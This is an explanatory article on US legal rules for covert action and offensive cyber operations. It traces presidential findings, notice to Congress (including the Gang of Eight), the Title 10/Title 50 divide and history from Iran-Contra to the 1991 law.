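# Authorization rules for covert action and offensive cyber operations

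## What counts as covert action and who carries it out

In United States law, covert action is government activity that aims to change political, economic or military conditions in another country while hiding the American role. Past cases include overthrowing a foreign government and supporting guerrillas against an occupying army. A president may order such an operation only after signing a finding, a classified determination that it is necessary and important, and certain members of Congress must be told of it. An offensive cyber operation, which disrupts, alters or destroys another party's computers, data or the equipment those computers control, can fall under these rules or under a separate, looser set for the armed forces. Which set applies matters for any plan to sabotage a rival's technology, such as a uranium plant in the 2000s or an artificial intelligence (AI) project now.

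### The legal definition

Congress defined covert action in 1991, in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The definition covers activity of the US government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". It sets no minimum size and does not specify the means, so a bribe, a shipment of rifles or a computer virus qualifies if it has that aim and the government intends to hide its role. An operation that newspapers expose within a week is still a covert action, because the test is what the government intended. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide for members of Congress, cites the former CIA director William Colby for the view that planners should assume the American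 role will come out at some point.

Covert action is a tool of policy that ranges from secret political campaigning and economic disruption to street demonstrations and coups. It differs from intelligence work, which is the collection and analysis of information. People tend to confuse the two because the CIA does both, and Wiant (2012), writing for teachers of the subject, warned against this.

The statute excludes from its definition of covert action any activity whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence (work against foreign spies), security measures for government programs, and administration. It also excludes traditional diplomatic and military activities, traditional law enforcement by American agencies, and routine support for any of these three. Routine support for other agencies' open activities abroad is excluded too. For example,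 an ambassador who privately presses a foreign minister to drop a trade measure is secretly trying to influence economic conditions abroad, but this is ordinary diplomacy and needs no finding.

Whether an activity counts as covert action therefore often depends on the words "primary", "traditional" and "routine", which the section does not define. "Traditional" matters most for the armed forces, because the exception for traditional military activities takes certain secret military operations out of the definition of covert action. The military can then run them without a finding. Congress and the Pentagon have disagreed more than once about how far this exception reaches. No covert action, whoever runs it, may be intended to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media inside the United States.

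A clandestine operation is one meant to go unnoticed, whether or not the government would admit to it afterwards. The term comes from military doctrine and has no general definition in statute. It is often used as a synonym for "covert", but a covert operation can be visible as long as its sponsor is hidden. The 1953 coup in Iran, which President Dwight D. Eisenhower authorized the CIA to orchestrate, was covert because anyone in Tehran could see that the government had fallen, but the CIA hid who was behind it. Recruiting a foreign official as a source is clandestine, because a source whose employers know about the arrangement is of little further use. Under present law, the coup would need a finding and the recruitment would not, although Congress may still have to be told about the recruitment.

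An operation can be both covert and clandestine. If malicious code wrecks a machine so that its owner blames faulty parts, both the attack and the attacker stay hidden. DeVine notes that clandestine activity in cyberspace may keep both the act and its American sponsorship secret. Such an operation looks like covert action under the statute, but its method looks like that of a clandestine military operation. The label determines who has to approve it and who in Congress finds out.

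### The agencies and their overseers

The CIA is the default agency for covert action. *Executive Order 12333*, the standing presidential order on intelligence work, bars any other agency from conducting covert action unless the president determines that that agency is "more likely to achieve a particular objective". The order exempts the armed forces during a war that Congress has declared, or during a period covered by a report under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on notifying Congress when troops enter hostilities.

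The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The NSA collects signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and copying data from foreign networks. It also protects the government's national security systems. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that an overhaul would divide the agency's work among five mission centers.

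Cyber Command is the military's command for operations in computer networks. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, ordered its creation in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), its operational force reached full strength in 2018, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people, and has been allowed since 2022 to add up to 14 more teams. Some teams defend military networks. Others track foreign hackers and block their attacks, and the combat mission teams conduct cyber operations in support of commanders elsewhere in the armed forces. The defense budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $4.1 billion for the command. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for the command's work "far exceeds the supply", according to Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026).

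One four-star officer runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, which are based at Fort Meade in Maryland. That officer therefore oversees both the people who enter foreign networks to gather intelligence and those who enter them to do damage. Congress has discussed splitting the two jobs since Cyber Command began work in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) presents the case for keeping them joined, which rests on a 2022 study sponsored by the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence. General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts until April 2025, summarized the study as finding that protecting the country would cost more and be less decisive under two leaders. This view deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from the institution whose powers are in question, but it has a real practical basis, since both organizations need the same access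 and the same scarce specialists.

Special operations forces are the military's units for raids, reconnaissance in hostile territory and work alongside foreign fighters. Their legal list of tasks includes "such other activities" as the president or the secretary of defense may specify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*, defense officials argued around 2011 that this wording gave both of them the flexibility to meet new circumstances. These troops can also carry out covert action, so using military personnel does not determine which rules apply. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has described the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan as a covert action executed under a military chain of command.

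Private companies may also begin to take part in offensive cyber operations. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was preparing to enlist firms against foreign cybercriminals. Nobody had yet settled how the government would pay the firms or what protection they would have.

Officials and lawyers distinguish military operations from covert action by referring to titles of the US Code, the collection of federal statutes arranged by subject. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains the rules for intelligence activities, including covert action. "Title 10" is shorthand for the military route and "Title 50" for the covert action route, and each route has its own chain of command, source of funding and overseers in Congress. The secretary of defense has powers under both titles,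 however, because several intelligence agencies, including the NSA, are part of the Department of Defense. Some lawyers therefore regard the two titles as mutually supporting rather than mutually exclusive, DeVine reports.

Congress divides oversight the same way. Two intelligence committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (created in 1976) and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (1977), oversee the intelligence agencies and receive findings. The armed services committees of the two chambers oversee military operations, including secret ones, and the appropriations committees control the money. The intelligence committees should generally hear of a covert action before it begins, whereas the armed services committees generally hear of a secret military operation after it has started, often in a briefing on a larger campaign. The rules reserve seats on each intelligence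 committee for members of the defense committees, so a few members serve on both. According to *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. The majority party chairs the committees, so Democrats will take over as chairs when the new Congress meets in January.

### Espionage and attack in computer networks

Cyber espionage copies information or monitors it in transit. The casebook chapter *Cyber-Attack v. Cyber-Exploitation* calls this "exploitation", in which the spy does not try to disrupt the system's normal operation. An attack does disrupt it, for example by shutting down an electricity grid or making a bank's data unreliable. The armed forces define offensive cyberspace operations as those "intended to project power by the application of force in and through cyberspace", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

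Spying and sabotage are easy to tell apart on paper, but in a computer network they are nearly the same until the last step. In both cases the intruder finds a flaw in the target's software or equipment, uses it to get in, and installs hidden code that allows a return visit. The operations differ only in the instructions the intruder then runs. For example, after the same months of work, an intruder with administrator's rights over a rival AI laboratory's computers could either copy or corrupt a model's files during its training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model.

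President Barack Obama's 2012 directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, usually called PPD-20, shows how hard it is to separate spying from offensive operations in advance. It was top secret until it leaked, and another order replaced it in 2018. The directive defined a "cyber effect" as the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, the information on them, or physical equipment they control. An operation intended to "enable or produce" such effects outside the government's own networks counted as offensive unless it was defensive or counted as collection. But the directive defined collection broadly, to include gathering information "that can be used for future operations" and even small effects on the target's machines, such as steps to avoid detection, if they were essential to the spying.

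A team could thus map a foreign network as collection, even with a later attack in mind, so long as intelligence was the primary purpose. The directive also gave a reason to start early, warning that an offensive capability may take considerable time and effort to build without existing access to the target. The statutory definition of covert action similarly excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, so spies can get into a network and stay there for years without a finding. If the president later wants to attack, the slow work of gaining access is already done, leaving only a decision that may have to be made quickly.

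A defender who finds hidden code in a network can seldom know whether the intruder came to spy or to do damage, and will be tempted to assume the worst. Governments also judge such intrusions differently depending on who carries them out. Schneier (2014), in *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*, observed that when Chinese hackers broke into US networks to spy, Americans spoke of cyberattacks and even of war. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the NSA was doing the same abroad, they described it as intelligence gathering of the kind everyone does in peacetime.

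Even a plainly destructive effect does not settle an operation's legal classification. According to DeVine, an offensive cyber operation may be classed as covert action only if a finding accompanies it and the government conducts it under section 3093. Read literally, this reverses the statute, which defines covert action by the nature of the activity and requires a finding for anything that fits the definition. In DeVine's description, the classification instead depends on which legal authority the government chooses to act under.

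Whichever route the government picks, the people who check an operation are close to the person who wants it. President George W. Bush's *Further Amendments to Executive Order 12333, United States Intelligence Activities* (2008) directed the National Security Council, the president's forum of senior security officials, to send the president a recommendation on every proposed covert action, "including all dissents". The president may overrule the dissents. Congress receives information under section 3093, but the section gives it no vote on whether an operation goes ahead. Such rules can force a president to put a decision in writing and to tell a few people who might object. It is unclear whether they can stop a mistaken or reckless secret attack when the people who sign off on it are the people who want it.

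## The written finding and notice to Congress, 1947 to 2010

Until 1974, no statute required the president to personally approve a covert action or tell Congress about it. The White House had its own procedures, which partly served to let the president deny knowing about operations. Congress then imposed the requirement for a presidential finding and the duty to report in stages, usually after an operation had failed or been reported in the newspapers. It wrote many clauses of the present law in response to specific episodes.

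### Approval by committee, 1947 to 1974

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, did not mention covert action, but it allowed the National Security Council to give the agency "such other functions and duties" related to intelligence. *Intelligence Oversight* (Conner, 1993) recounts that Clark Clifford, who helped draft the act, later testified that this wording was a deliberate catch-all. The drafters left covert action out because they thought advertising it would harm the country.

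In December 1947 a secret directive made the CIA responsible for psychological warfare. The agency got the job partly because it controlled money that it could spend without vouchers, according to the *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary history. A broader directive in June 1948 covered economic warfare, sabotage, demolition and support for guerrillas. Planners had to arrange each operation so that, if it came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

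The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, describes this deniability as a way to insulate presidents from the charge that they had approved an operation. Operations still needed approval, which from 1955 came from a small committee of officials representing the president, the secretary of state and the secretary of defense. The committee was first called the Special Group, then the 303 Committee, and from 1970 the 40 Committee. President Richard Nixon made the last change partly because the press had printed the old name.

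The CIA had considerable influence over which projects this committee reviewed. A 1962 memorandum by the agency's general counsel treated drafting proposals and getting policy approval for them as the CIA's responsibility. Until 1963, the CIA director alone decided which of the agency's projects went to the committee. After that, informal criteria applied, such as the risk of exposure and political sensitivity, and the CIA adopted a cost threshold of $25,000. The committee approved 163 covert actions under President John F. Kennedy and 142 under President Lyndon B. Johnson up to February 1967. Yet the Church Committee, a Senate investigation of 1975 and 1976, estimated that this committee considered only 14 percent of the several thousand projects the CIA undertook from 1961 on. The rest were low in cost and risk.

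During the committee's review, State Department objections changed or stopped some proposals, and the committee turned down others over the CIA director's protest. But a president could bypass the committee. In 1970, without the 40 Committee's knowledge, Nixon told the CIA director, Richard Helms, to arrange a military coup in Chile to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had won the most votes, from becoming president.

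The CIA informed Congress about operations as a courtesy. According to a CIA paper on the agency's dealings with Congress, directors told senior committee members about large projects at about the time they began, and no formal review followed. Many members preferred this arrangement. Conner reports that Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired the subcommittee on intelligence spending, did not want to know the details of the CIA's budget because he feared he might talk in his sleep.

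The Bay of Pigs, the CIA's landing of Cuban exiles in April 1961, is the first covert action for which records show advance notice to Congress. According to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history that the CIA published in 2008, CIA director Allen Dulles briefed a House subcommittee five weeks before the landing. Several members wondered how 1,000 exiles could defeat a Cuban army of 200,000, and Dulles replied that the landing would set off a general uprising. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to President Kennedy opposing the plan, and Kennedy let him make his case at a meeting in the State Department. The landing went ahead despite these doubts. No uprising followed, and Fidel Castro's forces killed 114 of the exiles and captured 1,189.

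### The president's signature and the first reports, 1974 to 1980

Congress changed this arrangement after the CIA's operations in Chile became public. In April 1974 the CIA director, William Colby, told a House subcommittee in closed session that the agency had worked against Allende's election in 1970. Michael Harrington, a congressman who had read the transcript, told the press what Colby had said. In December Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president found it "important to the national security" and reported it "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees. At first there were six, the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees of each chamber. Under the amendment, a president could no longer leave the decision to a committee of officials and later claim not to have known.

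The new reports soon led Congress to cut off money for a covert action. In July 1975 President Gerald Ford signed a finding to support two noncommunist groups in the struggle for control of Angola, and the CIA briefed the six committees. Senator Dick Clark, who had heard one of the briefings, traveled to Africa and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of the groups. In November Colby admitted in a closed session that the United States was supplying arms, and the *New York Times* reported his testimony the next day. Clark wrote an amendment cutting off the money, and Ford signed it in February 1976. According to Snider, Congress had never before ended a covert action by denying it funds.

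Meanwhile, the Church Committee found that the CIA had carried out more than 900 major covert action projects between 1961 and 1975, besides thousands of small ones. It also investigated plots to kill Castro and the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba. It found no document in which President Dwight D. Eisenhower or Kennedy had ordered an assassination, though it concluded that the CIA believed it was carrying out the wishes of the highest levels of government. Senator Frank Church, the chairman, had compared the agency to a rogue elephant. A parallel House investigation under Otis Pike concluded instead that the CIA had been "utterly responsive" to presidents. The dispute was hard to settle because deniability had kept the presidents' role out of the files, whereas a signed finding at least shows who gave the order.

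The Hughes-Ryan Amendment applied to every CIA operation, however small, and in 1978 the agency's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, complained that it had left the CIA's capability for covert action moribund. The two new intelligence committees agreed to a compromise that let a president sign a general finding covering routine, low-risk work for a broad purpose, such as propaganda against communism. The CIA and the State Department then set out the particular activities in a separate paper. Riskier operations still needed a specific finding. President Jimmy Carter's administration also began using a shorter document, the memorandum of notification, to add to or change an existing finding. A single finding can therefore cover many operations, as a 2018 finding on CIA cyber operations did.

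The Iran hostage crisis led to the next change. Carter told no committee about two rescue operations until they were over. In January 1980 CIA officers posing as a film crew brought out six American diplomats whom Canadians had sheltered in Tehran, and in April a military raid to free the hostages failed in the desert. Conner writes that Canada had helped on the condition that Congress not be told, and Congress learned of the first rescue only after three months. Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. He suggested that a smaller group could be told in future, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

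Congress took up the idea in the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, which let the president notify only the Gang of Eight. The act also ended reports to the original six committees, leaving only the two intelligence committees. It made clear that Congress had no power of approval. A president who gave no notice beforehand had to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and give his reasons, but the act set no deadline in days. During the drafting, the CIA's general counsel, Daniel Silver, told the Senate committee that in exceptional cases the president might rely on his constitutional authority and tell nobody in Congress in advance. Many members disagreed, but Congress left the question open.

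### Iran-Contra and the law of 1991

The law still had gaps. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment required findings only for the CIA. President Ronald Reagan extended the rule to other agencies in 1981, but by executive order, which a president can change. No statute required a finding to be in writing, though *NSDD 159*, a presidential directive of January 1985, did. It also required a group that included the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense to make a recommendation on each proposal.

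Six months later Reagan orally approved a covert action to sell antitank missiles to Iran through Israel, in the hope that Iran would secure the release of American hostages in Lebanon. Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, testified that Reagan had agreed to it on July 18, 1985, while in the hospital recovering from surgery. Shipments followed in August, September and November, and one hostage came home. Reagan first told investigators that he had approved these shipments and later that he had no memory of doing so, and there was no document to settle the matter.

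On November 25 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned that an airline the agency owned had flown one of the shipments. He refused to let the CIA help any further without a finding, and the general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, had a draft ready the next day. Reagan signed it on December 5. This finding approved the shipments after the fact and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Reagan signed another draft by mistake on January 6, 1986, and a final version on January 17. Under the final version, the United States would sell the missiles directly instead of through Israel, because Sporkin had come to agree with the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, that sending the arms through a third country would break the Arms Export Control Act.

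Staff of the National Security Council ran much of the operation and used some of the profits to support the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whose military aid Congress had cut off. Nobody had told the intelligence committees. According to Intel Today's *40 Years Ago — The Iran-Contra Scandal Revealed* (2026), a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales on November 3, 1986, more than fifteen months after the conversation in the hospital, and the diversion to the Contras came out three weeks later.

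The majority on the congressional committees that investigated blamed individuals for not following the law and did not think the law itself was deficient. Reagan nevertheless tightened the rules in October 1987. His directive banned retroactive findings and allowed oral approval only if a written finding followed within two working days. It also barred the National Security Council staff from conducting covert action. Senior officials had to review every operation once a year, and a finding lapsed unless the president renewed it. The president could still delay notice to Congress, as long as those officials reconsidered the reasons every ten days.

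Congress wanted such rules in a statute, where a later president could not rescind them. It disagreed with the White House over how long a president could delay notice. The Justice Department had argued in a December 1986 opinion that the words "timely notice" left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to report. In March 1988 the Senate voted 71 to 19 for a bill with a strict limit of 48 hours. Reagan would have vetoed it, and the House never took it up. His successor, George H. W. Bush, wrote to the committees in 1989 that in the rare cases without prior notice he expected to report "within a few days", though he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. Congress dropped the 48-hour limit in return for this letter. Bush still blocked the first version of the law in November 1990, mainly because it would have treated a mere request to a foreign government as a covert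 action. He signed a revised version in August 1991.

Conner regards the result as a sensible compromise that mainly wrote down what presidents already did. This is fair on late notice, since Congress got little more than a promise. But Reagan had ignored his own directive within six months of signing it, so putting the rule on written findings into statute was a real gain.

### What a finding must contain

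Section 3093 of the U.S. Code begins by requiring the president to determine that a covert action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The president alone judges whether an operation meets these tests. The requirement of an identifiable objective, which was not in the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, gives the committees something to measure an operation against later.

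A finding need not contain much detail. Reagan's (1981) *Finding Pursuant to Section 662* opened the covert war in Nicaragua. Its released text gives the scope as "Central America" and the purpose, apart from some blacked-out words, as supporting and conducting paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. The present statute would require more than this, but it does not require an estimate of the risks or the chance of success. Reagan's 1987 directive did require a risk assessment to accompany each finding.

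The president must put the finding in writing before the operation begins. If an emergency leaves no time for this, someone must record the decision when the president makes it, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. This deadline applies only to the written finding. It does not require the president to notify Congress within 48 hours, a limit the Senate sought in 1988 but failed to get.

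Except under that emergency procedure, a finding cannot authorize anything that has already happened, which rules out findings like the one Reagan signed on December 5, 1985. Section 3094 of the code also bars every agency from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. An official in any department who receives a request for money or aircraft therefore has a legal reason to ask for the finding first, as McMahon did.

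Each finding must list every agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. If the CIA planned to sabotage a foreign computer network through access that the NSA had gained, the finding would have to list the NSA, so the committees would know whom to question. Employees and contractors of agencies other than the CIA who take part must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules.

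The president must also state in the finding whether the plan is to make significant use of a third party, such as a foreign government or a private donor. Israel's part in the arms sales is the obvious precedent. The president does not have to name the third party.

Finally, no finding may authorize a breach of the Constitution or any federal statute, so a president could not use one to set aside the Arms Export Control Act. The clause does not mention treaties or the law of the country where the operation takes place. Sabotage is a crime almost everywhere, so a ban on breaking foreign law would have ended much of covert action.

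Operations also grow after the president signs a finding. In January 1980 Carter authorized the CIA to equip Afghan resistance fighters, and the agency bought Soviet-made weapons to hide the American role. Six years later Reagan approved sending the fighters American Stinger antiaircraft missiles under the same finding, although the CIA had at first objected that the missiles would make the American role impossible to deny. Snider reports that the CIA director, William Casey, briefed only the leaders and staff directors of the two committees, two days after the decision.

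The 1991 law requires the president to report any significant change, and any significant new undertaking under an old finding, in the same way as a finding. Congress added a list of factors in 2010 that the president must consider in deciding what is significant:

- a significant risk of loss of life
- a need for broader authority than before
- the spending of significant funds or other resources
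- a duty to notify Congress under the separate rules on intelligence funding
- a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked

A 2014 amendment also obliges the president to have a written plan for responding if a given type of covert activity becomes public.

### Who in Congress learns of a finding, and when

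There are three ways to give notice.

| Kind of notice | When the president may use it | Who learns, and when | What else the president owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full committees | The normal case | All members of both intelligence committees, before the operation starts | A written report |
| Gang of Eight | When limiting access is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" | The eight leaders, and any other congressional leaders the president adds, before the operation starts | Written reasons, a general description for the other committee members, and a review within 180 days |
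| Late notice | The statute sets no test | Both full committees, "in a timely fashion" | A statement of why there was no prior notice |

In all three cases, the chair of each intelligence committee receives a copy of the signed finding. The Gang of Eight option limits who is notified but still requires notice before the action starts. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the full committees afterwards and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) points out, apparently cannot limit that notice to the Gang of Eight.

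It is uncertain how long a president may delay notice. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text in 1991 wrote that "in a timely fashion" meant within a few days, but conceded that they could not rule out a president's claim of constitutional authority to wait longer. They explained that "extraordinary circumstances" meant an operation so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know about it. They expected the executive branch to limit knowledge of the operation just as strictly among its own officials. None of this is in the statute, so a president who interprets its words more broadly breaks no explicit rule.

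The 2010 amendments dealt mostly with the intelligence committee members whom a president excludes when restricting access to a finding. Before then, those members had no statutory right to know that the finding existed. Now the president must tell them that it exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days the president must also either open the finding to all members of both committees or submit a new statement of why access must stay limited. That statement goes only to the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service says it goes to every committee member, but the statute's text does not support that. The president can renew the restriction every 180 days without limit.

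In 2009 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would have let the committees, rather than the president, set the rules for restricted briefings. The Obama administration warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto, and the Senate's milder version became law.

The eight leaders could in principle decide to inform the full committees. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the floor, said in 1980 that the full committees would be informed "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate", under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules contain no such procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members have said that the executive branch insisted on whatever practice exists.

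DeVine describes briefings for an even smaller group, the Gang of Four, which consists of each party's senior member on each of the two intelligence committees. These briefings cover sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action. No statute provides for them, but the committees have accepted the practice.

### What Congress can do about an operation it dislikes

Congress cannot veto a finding. Members who learn of one can object in private and, if that fails, use their powers over funding, legislation and nominations.

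A member of Congress can object privately without penalty, and can do so before the operation starts, but the objection works only if the president is willing to listen. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, said in 2009 that he had once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. In 1970 Fulbright told Helms that he would expose on the Senate floor any attempt to upset the Chilean election, but the CIA's campaign against Allende continued, and Nixon expanded it.

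Funding gives Congress stronger control over covert action, but that control takes effect slowly. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from its Reserve for Contingencies, a fund that Congress fills each year. The agency has to notify Congress before drawing on the reserve but does not need a vote. Members vote on the money later, when the reserve needs refilling or the program needs its own budget. If Congress then refuses the money, section 3094 forbids the intelligence agencies to spend other funds on the activity.

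A law against a particular operation has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, so members tend to attach it to a spending bill that the president needs. Only the Senate votes on nominations, and its intelligence committee can hold up candidates for senior CIA posts to bargain over policy. Nominees also make promises, as Robert Gates did in 1991 when he was President George H. W. Bush's choice for CIA director. He said he would contemplate resigning if the president kept a covert action from Congress for more than a few days.

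The longest test of these powers was over Nicaragua. Reagan's finding of December 1981 authorized help for the Contras, exiles fighting the left-wing Sandinista government, and the administration briefed both intelligence committees. It described the aim as stopping the flow of weapons to guerrillas in El Salvador, but the Contras plainly wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas. In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 for an amendment by Edward Boland, chairman of its intelligence committee. The amendment prohibited support for the Contras "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". Reagan signed it because it allowed aid to continue, and officials kept insisting that overthrow was not their purpose.

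A year later Congress switched to a limit that was easier to check, capping the aid at $24 million and barring the CIA from using its contingency reserve to exceed the cap. The cap was meant to restrain the operation but made it more reckless, because the administration saw that the money would run out and decided to step up the attacks while it lasted. Early in 1984 the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan harbors, and by the first week of April ten commercial ships had hit them. Two Nicaraguans died and 15 sailors were injured, five of them from the Soviet Union.

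The mining also showed that a briefing can convey very little. Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, read in the press about the CIA's role and was furious. Casey answered that he had mentioned the mines in two committee hearings. Most members thought he should have said more about something close to an act of war. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12, and Casey apologized.

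In October 1984, nearly three years after the finding, Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency engaged in intelligence from spending money to support the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly. The National Security Council staff decided that the ban did not apply to them and continued the policy with money from foreign governments, private donors and, later, the profits of arms sales to Iran.

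In August 1985 Congress repealed Clark's ban on aid to armed groups in Angola, and Reagan began aiding the rebel movement UNITA, with weapons from March 1986. Lee Hamilton, then chair of the House intelligence committee, argued that covert action should support a policy the public already knew and understood, not change policy in secret. The House rejected his proposal to stop the aid until Congress had debated it openly, by 229 votes to 186.

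Critics of the program tried again under the elder Bush, proposing conditions instead of a ban. Two dissenting Democrats on the House intelligence committee and the chair of the Africa subcommittee drafted a bill that tied American military aid to Soviet conduct. Both powers would withdraw their lethal aid as Angola moved toward free elections. The House, the Senate and Bush accepted the approach. *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, a Just Security article about President Donald Trump's finding on Venezuela, credits these conditions with helping the election negotiations and cites a senior American official who later said that they had a good effect on both sides. This is a participant's account, as the writer was the Africa subcommittee's staff director at the time. Still, conditions that a president could accept did more in Angola than the outright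 ban did in Nicaragua.

Both programs were wars that lasted for years and needed new money every year. The press had reported on both, so members could debate them in public without revealing secrets. A single act of sabotage may be brief and unreported. The CIA could pay for it from the reserve and finish before the next budget, in which case Congress could act in time only through a private objection from the few members who know about it.

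### The dispute over telling only eight members

Supporters of notifying only a few members of Congress argue that wider notice increases the risk of leaks and can endanger lives. Harrington's disclosure about Chile and the leak of Colby's testimony on Angola both began with closed sessions of congressional committees. If word of the film-crew rescue had reached Tehran in January 1980, six diplomats and the officers sent to get them out might have died. Foreign partners may also refuse to help if they expect dozens of legislators to find out. Supporters of the Gang of Eight add that its members are the most powerful people in Congress, so they can object directly to the president and influence the budget if he ignores them.

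Critics reply that the eight leaders can do little with what they hear because they may not discuss it with anyone. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained in 2006 that members in such briefings could not take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller objected that officials had not given members a chance to approve or disapprove. Both were discussing an NSA surveillance program, not a covert action, but a leader briefed on a plan to damage a foreign facility is in the same position. The only experts available work for the agencies proposing the plan, so the leader cannot ask an independent engineer whether the damage would spread. The eight also have less influence over funding than it appears, because they would have to either tell colleagues about the plan or persuade them to withhold money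 without saying what it is for.

The argument that notifying Congress risks leaks also has limits. The arms sales to Iran were kept secret from every member of Congress but were still exposed in Beirut. The leaks of the 1970s occurred when several more committees handled such matters, and the 1980 law had cut the number to two before the Iran sales began.

Critics also believe that presidents use the restriction too often, but there are no good figures on its use. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service still listed as open questions whether presidents had used it only for operations that put lives at risk and whether they had given the reasons the law requires. One known case looks like misuse, because the secrecy did more to spare the administration a debate than to protect lives. In November 1985 Reagan signed a finding for nonlethal aid to UNITA, and the White House insisted on telling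 only the Gang of Eight. Within a few months UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, was in Washington, asking the intelligence committees in person for weapons.

Restricted notice is easy to defend for a rescue that lasts a few days, because the full committees can learn everything as soon as the hostages are safe. The 180-day review is a check on longer operations. An attack that ends within six months may never undergo that review, and by the time the other committee members read the finding, they can only review what has already happened.

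## Secret military operations and the Title 10 and Title 50 divide, 1991 to 2012

The 1991 law that made written findings a statutory requirement exempts "traditional military activities" from it. Congress explained that phrase only in committee reports, after long bargaining with the Pentagon and the White House.

### How the exception took shape

Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, reconstructs the bargaining from those reports. In the Senate intelligence committee's first version, in 1990, traditional military activities included almost every use of uniformed forces, even hostage rescues and raids to seize terrorists abroad. But the committee assumed that the government would acknowledge such operations at the time, and an operation it never acknowledged could not qualify. Chesney points out that this made the exception useless,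 because an operation the government means to acknowledge already falls outside the definition of covert action.

Defense officials objected that the bill might cover work never before treated as covert action, such as deceiving an enemy about military plans, some peacetime psychological operations and some of the groundwork for possible missions. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the bill's wording but rewrote the explanation of it. An unacknowledged operation could now count as a traditional military activity, rather than covert action, if military personnel carried it out under a military commander and an open American operation took place at the same time or immediately afterwards. President George H. W. Bush blocked the bill that November, mainly for other reasons, but he also complained that the definition might interfere with "the historic missions of the armed forces".

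The ground war against Iraq began in February 1991, during the next round of talks, and probably made the Pentagon more protective of secret work ahead of an invasion. By April the House intelligence committee had given up on an agreement and dropped the definition from its bill. The Senate committee kept negotiating and reached a compromise a few weeks later. Under it, an open operation no longer had to be under way or about to start, as long as the president or the secretary of defense had approved planning for one. Bush signed the law in August but implied that he would decide for himself which military activities were covert actions.

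### The three tests and how they stretch

DeVine quotes the final explanation, from the conference report of July 1991, which contains three tests. Military personnel must carry out the activity under the direction and control of an American military commander. The activity must precede and relate to hostilities that are under way or anticipated. The American role "in the overall operation" must be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it. The government never has to admit to the secret activity itself. For example, commandos could blow up a radar station the night before an invasion, and the government could deny it forever because the invasion would be public.

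The command test is the firmest, since it keeps the CIA from using the exception for operations it directs. But the president chooses who commands, so an operation with the same people, equipment and target may or may not need a finding, depending on who commands it. One officer runs both the NSA and Cyber Command at Fort Meade, so the order could come from the same person in either case.

The hostilities test is much looser. When fighting is already under way, it is hard to say where it stops. Chesney asks three questions that have no clear answer: which groups count as the enemy in a war against al-Qaeda and its associates, whether the war extends to countries where the United States has no open combat role, and whether hostilities in Iraq were still going on in late 2011.

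The category of "anticipated" hostilities is even broader. The conferees counted hostilities as anticipated once "operational planning" for them had been approved, and the armed forces constantly plan for wars that will probably never happen. Chesney describes an elaborate system in which the secretary of defense issues annual guidance on the contingencies commanders must plan for. Such planning can start years before any fighting. The Pentagon presumably has plans for war with every serious rival, so this part of the test may exclude very little.

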